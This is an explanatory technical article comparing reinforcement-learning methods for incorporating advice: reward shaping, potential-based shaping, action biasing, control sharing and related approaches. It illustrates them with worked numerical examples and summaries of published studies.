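# Policy shaping and action biasing compared with adding advice to the reward

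## How an agent learns from reward, and where advice can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. After each action, the agent's environment changes and the agent receives a number called the reward. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The agent needs no worked examples of good behaviour, but learning can be very slow because it starts with no knowledge of the task and tries many useless actions before it finds useful ones.

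Advice can shorten the search. An advisor is any outside source of guidance, such as a person, a hand-written program, another agent or a language model. Designers can use advice in two main ways. They can turn it into extra reward, so that the agent learns from both the task's own reward and the advice (the reward channel), or they can leave the reward unchanged and use the advice to influence which action the agent chooses (the policy channel). Two policy-channel methods are action biasing, which adds a bonus to the advised action when the agent chooses, and policy shaping, which in the narrower use of the term treats feedback as evidence about which action is best. Either channel can help when the advice is good. The differences between them appear when the advice is wrong and the agent must still learn the policy that is best under the task's own reward.

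### States, rewards and values

Researchers usually model a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, Knox and Stone (2012) define an MDP by six parts: a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T that gives the probability of each next state, a distribution D of starting states, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ that gives less weight to later rewards. A policy π is a rule that picks an action in each state or gives each action a probability.

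The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the discounted sum of its rewards from now on:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

When γ is close to 0, the agent values little beyond the next reward. When γ is close to 1, it values distant rewards almost as much as near ones (Poole and Lee, 2021, *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*).

A simple example is a task with one state and two actions. "Go" gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. "Stay" gives a reward of 0 and returns the agent to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9. Going immediately gives a return of 10. Staying once and then going gives 0.9 × 10 = 9, staying twice and then going gives 8.1, and never going gives 0. The best policy is therefore to go immediately.

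The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following a given policy from then on. Q* is the action value when that policy is the best one. In the small task, Q*(go) = 10 and Q*(stay) = 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, because an agent that has stayed once does best to go on its next turn. The action gap, the difference in value between the best action and another one, is 1. An agent that knows Q* needs no further planning, since it can take the action with the highest value in each state.

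In most tasks, the agent learns these values slowly. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of chess, where the reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The agent must then finish a whole game before it receives any reward that reflects how good its moves were. Yet Knox and Stone call the reward "flawless by definition" because, together with the transition function, it determines which policies are optimal. A human trainer, by contrast, has some idea of where a move will lead and can judge it within moments, but people make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards.

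Calling the reward "flawless" assumes that the reward function expresses what the designers want. In some tasks, the reward is faulty and the advice should take priority. In all other tasks, advice is wrong if it steers the agent away from the policy with the highest environment reward.

### One update in Q-learning, one in Sarsa

An agent that does not know R and T in advance must estimate action values from experience. In temporal-difference learning it does this after every step. It builds a fresh estimate from the reward it has just received and its discounted estimate of what comes next, and it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the fresh one. A learning rate α sets how far. Najar and Chetouani (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice*, set out the two standard versions. The Q-learning update is

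Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

and the Sarsa update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α (r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)).

Here s′ is the next state, and the expression in the outer brackets is the temporal-difference error. The two rules differ only in the value they use for s′. Q-learning uses the highest action value in s′, even if the agent then takes a different action, while Sarsa uses the value of a′, the action the agent takes next.

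Suppose an agent in the small task has already learned Q(go) = 10 but still has Q(stay) = 0, and α is 0.5. It stays, receives a reward of 0 and remains in the same state. Under Q-learning, the fresh estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so Q(stay) rises from 0 to 4.5. Under Sarsa, the update depends on the agent's next action. If it goes, Q(stay) also rises to 4.5. If it stays again, the fresh estimate is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, and Q(stay) does not change.

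Q-learning is therefore an off-policy method, meaning it learns the value of the best behaviour even while the agent behaves differently. Sarsa is on-policy and learns the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including any suboptimal actions. Advice that changes the agent's next action directly affects the new value estimate in Sarsa but not in Q-learning.

The agent still has to turn its values into actions. If it always took the action that looks best so far, it might never find out that another is better. A common remedy is ε-greedy choice, in which the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Another is softmax choice, which makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the power of its value. If there are two actions, with values of 10 and 9, a softmax agent takes the higher-valued one about 73 per cent of the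 time.

Some agents keep no action values. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters directly, so that actions followed by high returns become more likely. Actor-critic methods keep a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic), and update both using the critic's temporal-difference error.

### Four places for an advice signal

H(s, a) is the advice signal, the number that the advisor, or a model of the advisor, gives to action a in state s. Knox and Stone, computer scientists at the University of Texas at Austin, obtained theirs from their own system, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A person watches the agent and presses one button for approval or another for disapproval. The program fits a function, which they write as Ĥ, to these presses by regression, so it can predict the person's approval of actions the person never judged. Used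 alone, a TAMER agent takes whichever action has the highest H and ignores the environment reward. Such agents learned quickly but tended to level off below what reinforcement learning could eventually reach, so Knox and Stone combined the two.

In 2010 Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining H with Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads each correction back over recent steps. Some changed the agent's model at the outset, such as by adding H as an input or by training Q to imitate H before learning began. In 2012 Knox and Stone kept the four that had been largely effective and named them. In the formulas below, β is the advice weight, a prime marks a function that replaces the ordinary one, and argmax gives the action with the highest score.

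- Reward shaping: R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + βH(s, a). The agent learns its values from the environment reward and the advice added together.
- Q augmentation: Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + βH(s, a). The agent uses the raised or lowered value wherever it would have used Q, both when it chooses and when it updates.
- Action biasing: a = argmaxₐ (Q(s, a) + βH(s, a)). The advice counts at the moment of choice, and the agent goes on learning Q from the environment reward only.
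- Control sharing: P(a = argmaxₐ H(s, a)) = min(β, 1). With this probability the agent takes the advisor's preferred action, and otherwise it chooses in its usual way.

Suppose the small task also has a mistaken advisor, who gives "stay" a signal of 1 and "go" a signal of 0. β is 0.5, and the agent is a Q-learner whose values are already correct, at 10 for "go" and 9 for "stay". The agent stays once, perhaps only to explore. Without advice, its value for "stay" would not change, because the new estimate of 9 equals the old one. With advice, the update is as follows.

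| Method | Scores for go and stay at the moment of choice | Error after one "stay" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | 10 and 9 | 0.5 + 9 − 9 = +0.5 |
| Q augmentation | 10 and 9.5 | 0 + 9 − 9.5 = −0.5 |
| Action biasing | 10 and 9.5 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Control sharing | "stay" half the time, otherwise 10 and 9 | 0 + 9 − 9 = 0 |

Reward shaping leads the agent to raise a value that was already correct. Q augmentation leads it to lower one. The advice raises the prediction to 9.5, but experience supports only 9, so repeated updates reduce Q(stay) until the augmented value is 9 again. In a task this small, practice therefore cancels the effect of the advice. Action biasing and control sharing leave the values unchanged.

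All four formulas use β for the weight, but its meaning differs between rows. In the first three, β converts the advisor's units into units of reward or value, so a sensible setting depends on the size of the numbers in the task. In control sharing, β is a probability, and only the advisor's ranking of the actions matters, not the size of H. In this example, a β of 0.5 doesn't change the greedy choice under action biasing, but it makes a control-sharing agent follow the mistaken advisor on about half its turns.

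Najar and Chetouani classify methods by whether the advice affects the reward function, the value function, the policy or the final decision. They put action biasing and control sharing under policy shaping, in a broad sense of the term, and reserve "decision biasing" for advice that steers a choice without changing the policy and without a model of the advisor. Poole and Lee use three categories (reward, value and policy) and also put these two methods under policy. Q augmentation falls under value shaping in both reviews. It does not fit neatly into either of the two broad channels, because its advice both steers the choice and enters the update. Some of the four formulas do not work for every kind of agent. Q augmentation and action biasing both need an action value to add to, and in 2010 Knox and Stone warned that their analysis would not apply to algorithms that search for a policy directly.

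Knox and Stone argue that human feedback, H, resembles an action value more than a reward, because the person giving it has already considered the later consequences. If they are right, H fits poorly into reward shaping, where the learning rule adds up rewards over time to work out long-term consequences that H already includes. Adding H to Q, or comparing actions by H directly, instead treats H as a judgement on a single choice. The argument assumes that the person understands the task, and it is weaker for an advisor who reacts only to what has just happened.

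The four formulas describe a single moment, but in practice the weight usually changes over time. In 2010, Knox and Stone required the influence of H in their combinations to fade with time or with repeated visits to similar states, so that the set of optimal policies would remain unchanged. After each episode (one attempt at the task from start to finish), they multiplied the weight by 0.98 in reward shaping and action biasing, and the probability by 0.98 in control sharing. They kept the weight constant in Q augmentation.

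### Three meanings of "reachable"

People often defend a method of taking advice by saying that the optimal policy stays reachable. This claim combines three separate questions, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Advice may change the objective the agent maximises so that the best policy under it is no longer the best policy for the environment. One can check this from the objective alone, before the agent takes a step. Action biasing and control sharing leave the best policy under the objective unchanged, because the agent's values still refer to R alone. With reward shaping, the result depends on what the designer adds, since the agent can collect a bonus again each time it returns to the same state.

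Even if the objective is intact, advice on the policy channel can keep the agent from learning the right values. The agent learns an action's value from experience of that action, and the advice determines which experience it gets. With control sharing at β = 1 and no decay, the agent in the small task follows its advisor and always stays. It never tries "go", so Q(go) remains at its initial value.

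The choice between Q-learning and Sarsa also affects the values the agent learns. Suppose control sharing uses a constant β of 0.5 and the agent goes whenever the choice is its own. Q-learning still gives "stay" a value of 9. Sarsa allows for the even chance that the agent will stay again on the next turn, so its value solves q = 0.9 × (0.5q + 0.5 × 10), which is about 8.2. That value is accurate for the behaviour the agent follows but too low for the best behaviour. The two actions keep their order here, but they may not in a larger task, because an action leading into states where the advisor errs will look worse than it is. Knox and Stone say that both action biasing and control sharing leave the agent "to learn accurate values from its experience". Their own agents used Sarsa(λ), so in their case this is true of the best policy's values only to the extent that the advice has faded.

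An agent's final behaviour may not follow the values it has learned, even when those values are correct. For example, an action-biasing agent may correctly learn a value of 10 for "go" and 9 for "stay", yet still stay every time if its advisor's bonus for staying never fades and is larger than the gap of 1.

The three failures also need different repairs. If a standing bonus is overriding correct values, the designer can remove it and the agent will act well on the next step. An agent that has never tried "go" first needs new experience, which it will get only if it explores or if its starting estimate for that action is high enough for it to select the action. Reward shaping changes the values themselves, so after the designer removes the extra reward, the agent must still unlearn its estimates one update at a time.

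## Adding advice to the reward

In reward shaping, the agent learns from R + βH, and the learning rule carries each bonus back to the earlier steps that lead to it. Small bonuses can therefore add up, as they do in the go/stay task. With the mistaken advisor who favours staying, each "stay" earns β, so staying for ever earns β + 0.9β + 0.81β + …, which adds up to 10β. Going at once still earns 10, so any β above 1 makes the agent loop. Staying n times and then going never beats both of these options, because it earns 10β + 0.9ⁿ(10 − 10β), which is highest at n = 0 if β is below 1 and keeps rising with n if β is above 1.

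Suppose β is 2 and the agent starts with the correct values of 10 for "go" and 9 for "stay". It stays once and makes a full backup, an update with a learning rate of 1 that replaces the old estimate with the new one. The new value of "stay" is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11, which is higher than the value of "go". Further backups give 11.9, then 12.71, and the value climbs towards 20. The error also spreads to states where the advisor gave no opinion. An unrewarded action that leads into this state should be worth 9, but the agent now learns a value of 18.

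If the designer then withdraws the advice, the value of "stay" falls by a tenth with each full backup: 18, 16.2, 14.58, 13.12, 11.81, 10.63 and 9.57. The agent needs seven backups before "go" looks better again, or fourteen with a learning rate of 0.5. An action-biasing agent would choose "go" on the next turn, because the advice never changed its values.

Action biasing also goes wrong once β passes 1, but the two methods share this threshold only because the task is so small. Suppose that in a larger task, a wrong turn has a value 1 lower than the right one, and that the wrong turn and the nine steps after it each carry a bonus of 0.2. Under action biasing, only the first bonus affects the choice of turn. Since 0.2 is less than 1, the agent turns the right way. Under reward shaping, all ten bonuses affect that choice, and with γ at 0.9 they add up to about 1.3, so the agent turns the wrong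 way.

### The bicycle that rode in circles

The best-known case of such a loop comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, by Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), who used Sarsa(λ) to train an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their description of their first attempt, in which steering towards the goal earned a bonus and steering away from it cost nothing. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, collecting the bonus whenever it headed towards the goal and losing nothing on the way back.

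Klassen reduces the problem to a short row of states with a goal at one end. Each move along the row gives a reward of -1 and reaching the goal gives 100, with no discounting. The designer adds 3 to the reward for each move towards the goal. A step forward then gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so the agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back. If it repeats this often enough, it collects more reward than it would get from reaching the goal.

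Designers still face this problem. In *FRESH*, Xiao, Clark and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to predict a person's judgements of actions and states in two Atari video games, Bowling and Skiing. If the networks were confident enough, the agent received an extra 0.2 for taking the action they predicted to be best and an extra 0.1 for reaching a state they predicted to be good. Early in training, when there was little varied feedback to learn from, the agent could become stuck in a cycle. Xiao and colleagues offset the bonus with a penalty for steps on which the screen hardly changed. This worked in their two games, but it works only on loops in which the agent barely moves, so it would not have stopped an agent from riding a bicycle in a wide circle.

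### Potential-based shaping

A more general repair is to make the agent pay back the bonus when it retreats. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds to the reward for moving from s to s′ the amount

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In Klassen's row of states, the potential rises by 3 with each step towards the goal. A step forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a step back now loses 3, so stepping forward and back gives a total reward of -2, the same as without advice.

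Over a whole sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

The term γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels −γΦ(s₁) in the second, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. If γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single steps may still earn a positive bonus. However, no policy can raise its total return by going round in a loop.

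Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. The proof, as Klassen sets it out, starts from the equation that the optimal values satisfy:

Q\*(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ maxₐ′ Q\*(s′, a′)].

E is the average over the possible next states. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides, then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again:

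Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ (Q\*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))].

The first three terms in the brackets are the shaped reward, R + F. So Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s) satisfies the optimal-value equation of the shaped task and gives that task's optimal values. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), which leaves the order of the actions and the gaps between their values unchanged. It also lowers the values of any fixed policy by Φ(s), so a policy that is nearly optimal in the shaped task is nearly optimal in the original.

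In the go/stay task, suppose an advisor overrates the starting state by giving it a potential of 20, while the end of the task has a potential of 0. "Stay" now earns 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2, and "go" earns 10 − 20 = −10. Going immediately has a value of −10, and staying once before going has a value of −2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11. Both values are 20 lower than before, so going immediately is still better by 1.

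The potential at the end of an episode is usually set to zero, because a wrong value there can change what a shaped agent learns, a result Bahrpeyma credits to Marek Grześ (2017). If the state had a potential of 0 and the end of the task had −12, going would earn 10 + 0.9 × (−12) = −0.8, and the agent would do better to stay for ever and earn nothing. When the agent learns the potential from data, the designer must impose the zero, since learning doesn't guarantee it.

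Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. If a designer knows nothing about a task's transitions and rewards, a bonus that depends only on the transition is guaranteed to be safe only if it is potential-based, apart from harmless changes such as multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Other bonuses can still be safe in a particular task. The mistaken advisor's bonus for staying is not potential-based, yet at β = 0.5 the agent learns 10 for "go" and 9.5 for "stay" and still goes. However, the designer can know that 0.5 is safe only by knowing that the gap without the bonus is 1.

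A potential can preserve the best policy without helping the agent find it. Klassen notes that an ideal choice is the optimal value of each state, because every state in the shaped task then has an optimal value of zero. In the go/stay task, that potential is 10. "Go" then earns 0 and "stay" earns −1, so the agent can tell which action is better from the immediate reward alone. In 2003 Eric Wiewiora proved a related result for agents that keep a separate value for each state and action in a table. An agent with potential-based shaping makes the same sequence of updates as an unshaped agent whose values start at Φ(s) instead of zero, and the two behave identically if they choose actions using only the differences between values. For such agents, this kind of advice amounts to a first guess at each state's value, which experience then corrects. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the same equivalence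 for neural networks.

### Look-ahead advice and the correction at the moment of choice

A potential over states cannot directly express a preference between actions, and much advice takes that form: turn left here, do not brake there. Wiewiora, Garrison Cottrell and Charles Elkan extended the method in 2003 by giving a potential to each pair of state and action. In their look-ahead advice the added reward is

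F(s, a, s′, a′) = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The sum cancels as before, but the remainder is now −Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another. The agent learns Q\*(s, a) − Φ(s, a), and the action with the highest learned value may not be the best one. To recover the best policy, it has to add the potential back when it chooses, and take the action with the highest Q + Φ.

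Without this correction, good advice can lead the agent to choose the wrong action. Suppose an advisor correctly favours going and gives "go" a potential of 2 and "stay" a potential of 0. The agent learns a value of 10 − 2 = 8 for "go" and 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 9 for "stay". If it compared these values directly, it would stay. Adding the potentials back gives 10 for "go" and 9 for "stay", so the agent goes.

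The rule has the same form as action biasing, with Φ in place of βH. In action biasing, the added term pushes the agent away from the actions it values most. In look-ahead advice, the term removes a distortion that the shaped reward has put into the values, so the designer must keep it permanently. Advice on actions that is given through the reward must therefore be added again when the agent chooses an action, or the best policy is not preserved. The term also provides most of the advice at the start, because an agent whose values are all zero chooses by Φ alone.

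### Dynamic potential-based advice

An advisor who wants to encourage an action may not know how to express this preference as a potential. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who favours the same action in two states and assigns it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, and the agent takes it again there, the added reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the agent gets no bonus for following the advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues wanted to let the advisor state the bonus H directly and have the agent work out a matching potential.

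Their method, dynamic potential-based advice, gives the agent a second value function, Φ, which it learns alongside Q. The reward for this second function is the advice with its sign reversed, −H. After each step the agent updates Φ in the way Sarsa updates Q, with a separate and faster learning rate, and then pays itself the shaping reward

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a).

Reversing the sign lets the agent receive the bonus the advisor asked for as a difference of potentials. Once Φ has converged for a fixed policy, Φ(s, a) equals −H(s, a) plus the discounted average of Φ at the next step, so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) equals H(s, a) on average.

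In 2012, Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed that a potential over states can change during learning, provided that each bonus uses the potential of s when the agent leaves it and the potential of s′ when the agent arrives there. Harutyunyan and colleagues extended the argument to potentials that also depend on actions. They added up the bonuses from the first step of learning, found a remainder of −Φ₀(s, a), and concluded that the agent should choose actions by Q + Φ₀. If the initial potential Φ₀ is zero, the agent can choose by Q alone.

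Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in this step. An agent that reaches state s at time t collects its future bonuses from time t onwards, so the sum must start there. The terms cancel as before, but they leave −Φₜ(s, a), the potential as it stands at that moment. The correct rule is

a = argmaxₐ (Q(s, a) + Φₜ(s, a)).

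The 2015 rule is correct only for the first state and action the agent ever visits. With a potential over actions, this error can reverse the order of the actions in a state. It would not affect their order with a potential over states, because −Φₜ(s) is the same for every action in s.

The go/stay task shows this with the mistaken advisor at β = 2. If the agent keeps staying, Φ(stay) settles at −2/(1 − 0.9) = −20, and the shaping reward for each "stay" is 0.9 × (−20) + 20 = 2. The agent learns 20 for "stay" and 10 for "go", as it does under plain reward shaping. Adding Φ₀ = 0 to these values changes nothing, so the agent loops. Adding the current Φ of −20 instead gives 0 for "stay", which is what staying for ever is worth, and the agent chooses "go". The method aims for a shaping reward that equals H on average. If it achieves this, the agent is maximising R + H, so any advice that would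 mislead it when added plainly can mislead it here too.

The original experiments could not reveal this, because the advice in them was helpful. In one, the agent had to cross a 20 by 20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advisor rewarded every move right or down. An agent that added the bonus to its reward became worse over 100 episodes as it found a cycle that earned reward. The agent with dynamic advice received the same advice but learned faster than one with no advice. One plausible reason for the difference is that Φ starts at zero and the bonus builds up gradually, which gives the agent time to find the goal first.

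The other experiment used cart-pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The advisor rewarded pushes in the direction the pole was leaning. Plain addition did less damage here, since an agent that keeps collecting the bonus also keeps the pole up. Harutyunyan and colleagues point out that it still changes the best policy, because holding the pole perfectly upright is optimal in the original task but earns no bonus.

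Behboudian and colleagues therefore built a task with misleading advice on a two-by-two grid. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. The advisor gives a reward of 1 for moves away from the goal. From a square beside the goal, the agent gets 1 whether it finishes or steps away, but if it steps away it can still reach the goal later. The agents learned by Sarsa with γ at 0.3, and the probability of a random action fell from 0.1 to 0. Over 50 runs, agents using the 2015 rule did not converge to the shortest path. Raising the initial probability of a random action to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help, so the failure was not due to too little exploration. Agents that added the current Φ found the shortest path despite the advice.

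Behboudian and colleagues then reversed the advice so that it rewarded moves towards the goal. The corrected agents still found the best policy, but more slowly than agents with no advice. They attribute this to the timing of the correction. Positive advice steadily lowers Φ. Suppose Φ for the advised action was −1 when the agent last received a shaping reward for it, which raised the action's Q by 1. If Φ has fallen to −1.5 by the next choice, the agent subtracts 1.5 from a Q that rose by only 1, so the advised action looks worse than it would without advice.

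The failure in the small grid is enough to disprove a general guarantee, and the derivation explains why it happens. The slowdown is a narrower finding because it may vary with the task and the two learning rates, which they chose from four candidate values. They proposed replacing the method with policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which keeps advice out of the reward and biases the choice of action by an amount that fades to zero.

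### Safe bonuses beyond the potential-based form

Later work on this problem has come largely from research on intrinsic motivation, in which a program rewards the agent for exploring, for example with a bonus for states it has rarely seen. Like most advice, these bonuses are not differences of potentials. Bahrpeyma describes two methods that Forbes and colleagues published in 2024. Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation gives the bonuses as usual and subtracts their expected total at the end of the episode. Generalized Reward Matching lets the designer spread the subtractions over the episode, provided that each bonus is subtracted in full and never before the agent receives it. Because later rewards count for less, the amount subtracted has to grow with the delay. With γ at 0.9, a bonus of 2 requires subtracting 2/0.9, or about 2.22, one step later.

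Both methods require future bonuses to have the same expected total whichever action the agent takes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) drops this condition and proves that a wider class of bonuses is safe. In the earlier go/stay task with β at 0.5, for example, the bonus favours staying, but by less than the gap, so "go" remains best. The new method converts any bonus into one that keeps the best action best. It uses the agent's own estimates of future environment reward and future bonus, and adds a correction where the bonus would otherwise lift a worse action to the level of the best one or push a best action below it. Bahrpeyma reports that in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with rare rewards, this preserved the benefit of the exploration bonus, whereas agents using the earlier corrections did no better than an agent with no bonus.

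The drawback of this freedom is that protection depends on what the agent has learned. Potential-based shaping is safe even if the agent's value estimates are useless, because the bonuses cancel out. The 2025 method has to estimate which actions are best under the environment reward in order to protect them, and that estimate is poor early in training. Its guarantee applies to the policy that a stable agent finally settles on.

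Lidayan and colleagues (2025) instead let the potential depend on the agent's whole history of experience. They show that if the potential is bounded and only rises during training, the agent's return under the environment reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the optimum. Because the potential is bounded, its increases must shrink towards zero, and so must the advantage that any behaviour can gain from them.

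Bahrpeyma's August 2026 review adds an account of where these proofs stop applying in practice. Many agents store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them again later. If the potential has changed in the meantime, the program must recompute both parts of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) with the same potential, because updating only one breaks the cancellation. Even then, the reward keeps changing as the agent learns, and the theorems do not cover how well a neural network learns from such a reward. The proofs can also miss effects on learning speed. In theory, adding a constant to every potential does not change the optimal policy, but Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that it measurably changed how well shaping worked for agents that use neural networks.

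### Bonuses that fade to zero

A designer can avoid all these constructions by gradually reducing β to zero. The shaped reward R + βH then approaches R, so in the limit the advice no longer distorts what the agent maximises, whatever form H takes. The distortion may end sooner, as in the go/stay task, where it ends when β drops below 1. If β starts at 2 and the designer multiplies it by 0.98 after each episode, as Knox and Stone did in their experiments, this happens after 35 episodes.

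As the bonus fades, the learned values adjust only as fast as the agent updates them. Designers often lower the learning rate during training, and if it reaches zero before the bonus has faded, the values stay inflated. A schedule that lowers β by episode count also works only if episodes end. If an agent stayed forever, its β would never fall unless the designer limited episode length or random exploration eventually made the agent leave.

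Xiao and colleagues mention that their weights of 0.2 and 0.1 could decay, but they kept them constant because that worked well in their games. With a constant weight, the agent keeps maximising the sum of the game's reward and its trainer's predicted approval. The best policy for that sum may not be the best policy for the game, even if the agent scores well.

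## Biasing the choice of action

In action biasing, the agent learns Q from the environment reward alone and adds the bonus βH to Q only when choosing an action. On each visit to a state, it therefore adds the bonus to the current Q.

A constant bonus matters most at the start, when the values are all alike. Suppose an agent in the go/stay task starts with both values at zero. If the advisor favours going, any positive β makes the agent go. It collects 10 and, with a learning rate of 0.5, raises Q(go) to 5. If the advisor instead favours staying and β is 0.5, the agent stays and learns nothing until it happens to try going at random. That one trial raises Q(go) to 5, which is more than the bonus of 0.5, so the agent then chooses to go. Advice stops affecting the choice once the learned gap between two actions' values exceeds the bonus. Where the true gap is smaller than the bonus, the agent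 keeps following the advice until the designer lowers β.

### Heuristically Accelerated Q-Learning

As Knox and Stone point out, action biasing uses the selection rule of Heuristically Accelerated Q-Learning (HAQL), an algorithm from 2004. *Heuristically Accelerated Reinforcement Learning* (Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa, 2012) gives the general form. With a fixed probability, the agent takes the action with the highest Q + ξH, where ξ is the advice weight, and otherwise it takes a random action. The designer can also raise H to a power, and when that power is 1, the formula is the action-biasing rule.

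In HAQL, the bonus H must be large enough to change the choice of action but otherwise as small as possible, to limit the harm if the advice is wrong. Bianchi and colleagues therefore give the advised action a bonus equal to the highest value in the state, minus the advised action's own value, plus a small number η. All other actions get zero. For example, if three actions have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, the advisor favours the first, and η is 0.01, the bonus is 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.01 = 0.21. This raises the first action's score to 1.21, the highest of the three.

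This recipe solves the problem of units because the bonus matches the scale of the values. But it also removes the protection that experience gave against bad advice in the go/stay example. If the agent recomputes H as it learns, the bonus grows with the gap, and at full weight the advised action always wins by η. If η is 0.01, the gap is 1, and a mistaken advisor favours staying, then staying gets a bonus of 1.01. The agent will stay on every non-random turn unless the weight ξ drops below about 0.99.

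Bianchi and colleagues prove that the learned values nevertheless converge to the optimal ones. Their theorem covers deterministic tasks with finitely many states and actions and bounded rewards, and it requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often. H is not used in the update, so it could break only the last condition, and the random actions ensure that this condition still holds. The theorem covers only the learned values, so the agent may still choose worse actions. In the example above, the agent still stays after correctly learning that going is worth 10 and staying 9.

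The same bias can be added to a softmax choice, where it shifts the action probabilities gradually instead of switching the action at a threshold. If going has a value of 10 and staying has a value of 9, the agent goes with a probability of 73 per cent. A bonus of 0.5 for staying lowers that to 62 per cent.

Bianchi and colleagues ran one of their experiments on mountain car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley to gain enough speed to reach the top of a hill. The heuristic was to push in whichever direction the car was already moving. They added it to three learning algorithms and averaged the results over 30 training sessions of at most 500 episodes.

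| Algorithm | Steps in best solution, without and with heuristic | Seconds to find it, without and with heuristic |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 430 and 115 | 31 and 7 |
| Sarsa(λ) | 171 and 119 | 41 and 4 |
| Q(λ) | 123 and 107 | 24 and 4 |

The gain was in learning speed, since the algorithms' results drew closer together as training went on. The advice was also sound, though it did not fully solve the task. The step counts do not show which agent earned the most reward, because each push carried a penalty of 10 and each step of coasting a penalty of only 1, so a slower route with fewer pushes could have earned more.

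### Control sharing and the reuse of old policies

In control sharing, the agent follows the advisor with probability β, without comparing the advice with the learned values. Knox and Stone write that while the advisor is choosing, the learning agent "observes and updates as if it were making the choice", and they liken this to a demonstration.

In go/stay, suppose the agent follows a mistaken advisor and stays half the time, and goes on all its other turns. Let v be the value of behaving like this from the start. Half the time the agent goes and receives 10, and half the time it stays and faces the same prospect one step later, so

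v = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.9v,

which gives v = 5/0.55, or about 9.09. The mistaken advisor costs the agent 0.91 out of 10. For any β the value is 10(1 − β)/(1 − 0.9β), which is 9.89 when β is 0.1 and 5.26 when it is 0.9. Control sharing therefore loses a little at every positive β. Action biasing loses nothing in this task while β is below 1, and then a Q-learning agent loses everything, because it never goes.

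Knox and Stone call control sharing equivalent to an older method, π-reuse, from Fernández and Veloso's *Probabilistic Policy Reuse in a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2006). π-reuse helps an agent learn a new task by using a policy it learned for an earlier one. The agent follows the old policy with probability ψ and the new one otherwise, with some random actions mixed in. In control sharing, the advisor's preferred actions serve as the old policy.

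The two methods fade the advice differently. Knox and Stone reduced β only between episodes, so the advisor chose about half the actions by the 36th episode and almost none by the end. Fernández and Veloso multiplied ψ by 0.95 after each step and reset it to 1 at the start of every episode. The old policy therefore chooses the first action of each episode, and by the 15th step its chance of choosing the action is slightly below half. They also made the new policy more greedy as ψ fell. When ψ is 0.5, the agent follows the old policy half the time, takes the best action under its new values a quarter of the time, and acts at random for the rest. The old policy can thus lead the agent to a promising area, and the new policy can complete the task from there.

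Because ψ returns to 1 in every episode, the agent never comes to follow only its own policy during training. In 2006 Fernández and Veloso required a learning algorithm that can learn one policy while executing another, such as Q-learning. In *Learning domain structure through probabilistic policy reuse in reinforcement learning* (2012), they say instead that any algorithm will work, and mention applications with Sarsa(λ). Sarsa can run under π-reuse, but it learns the values of the mixture, as it does under control sharing.

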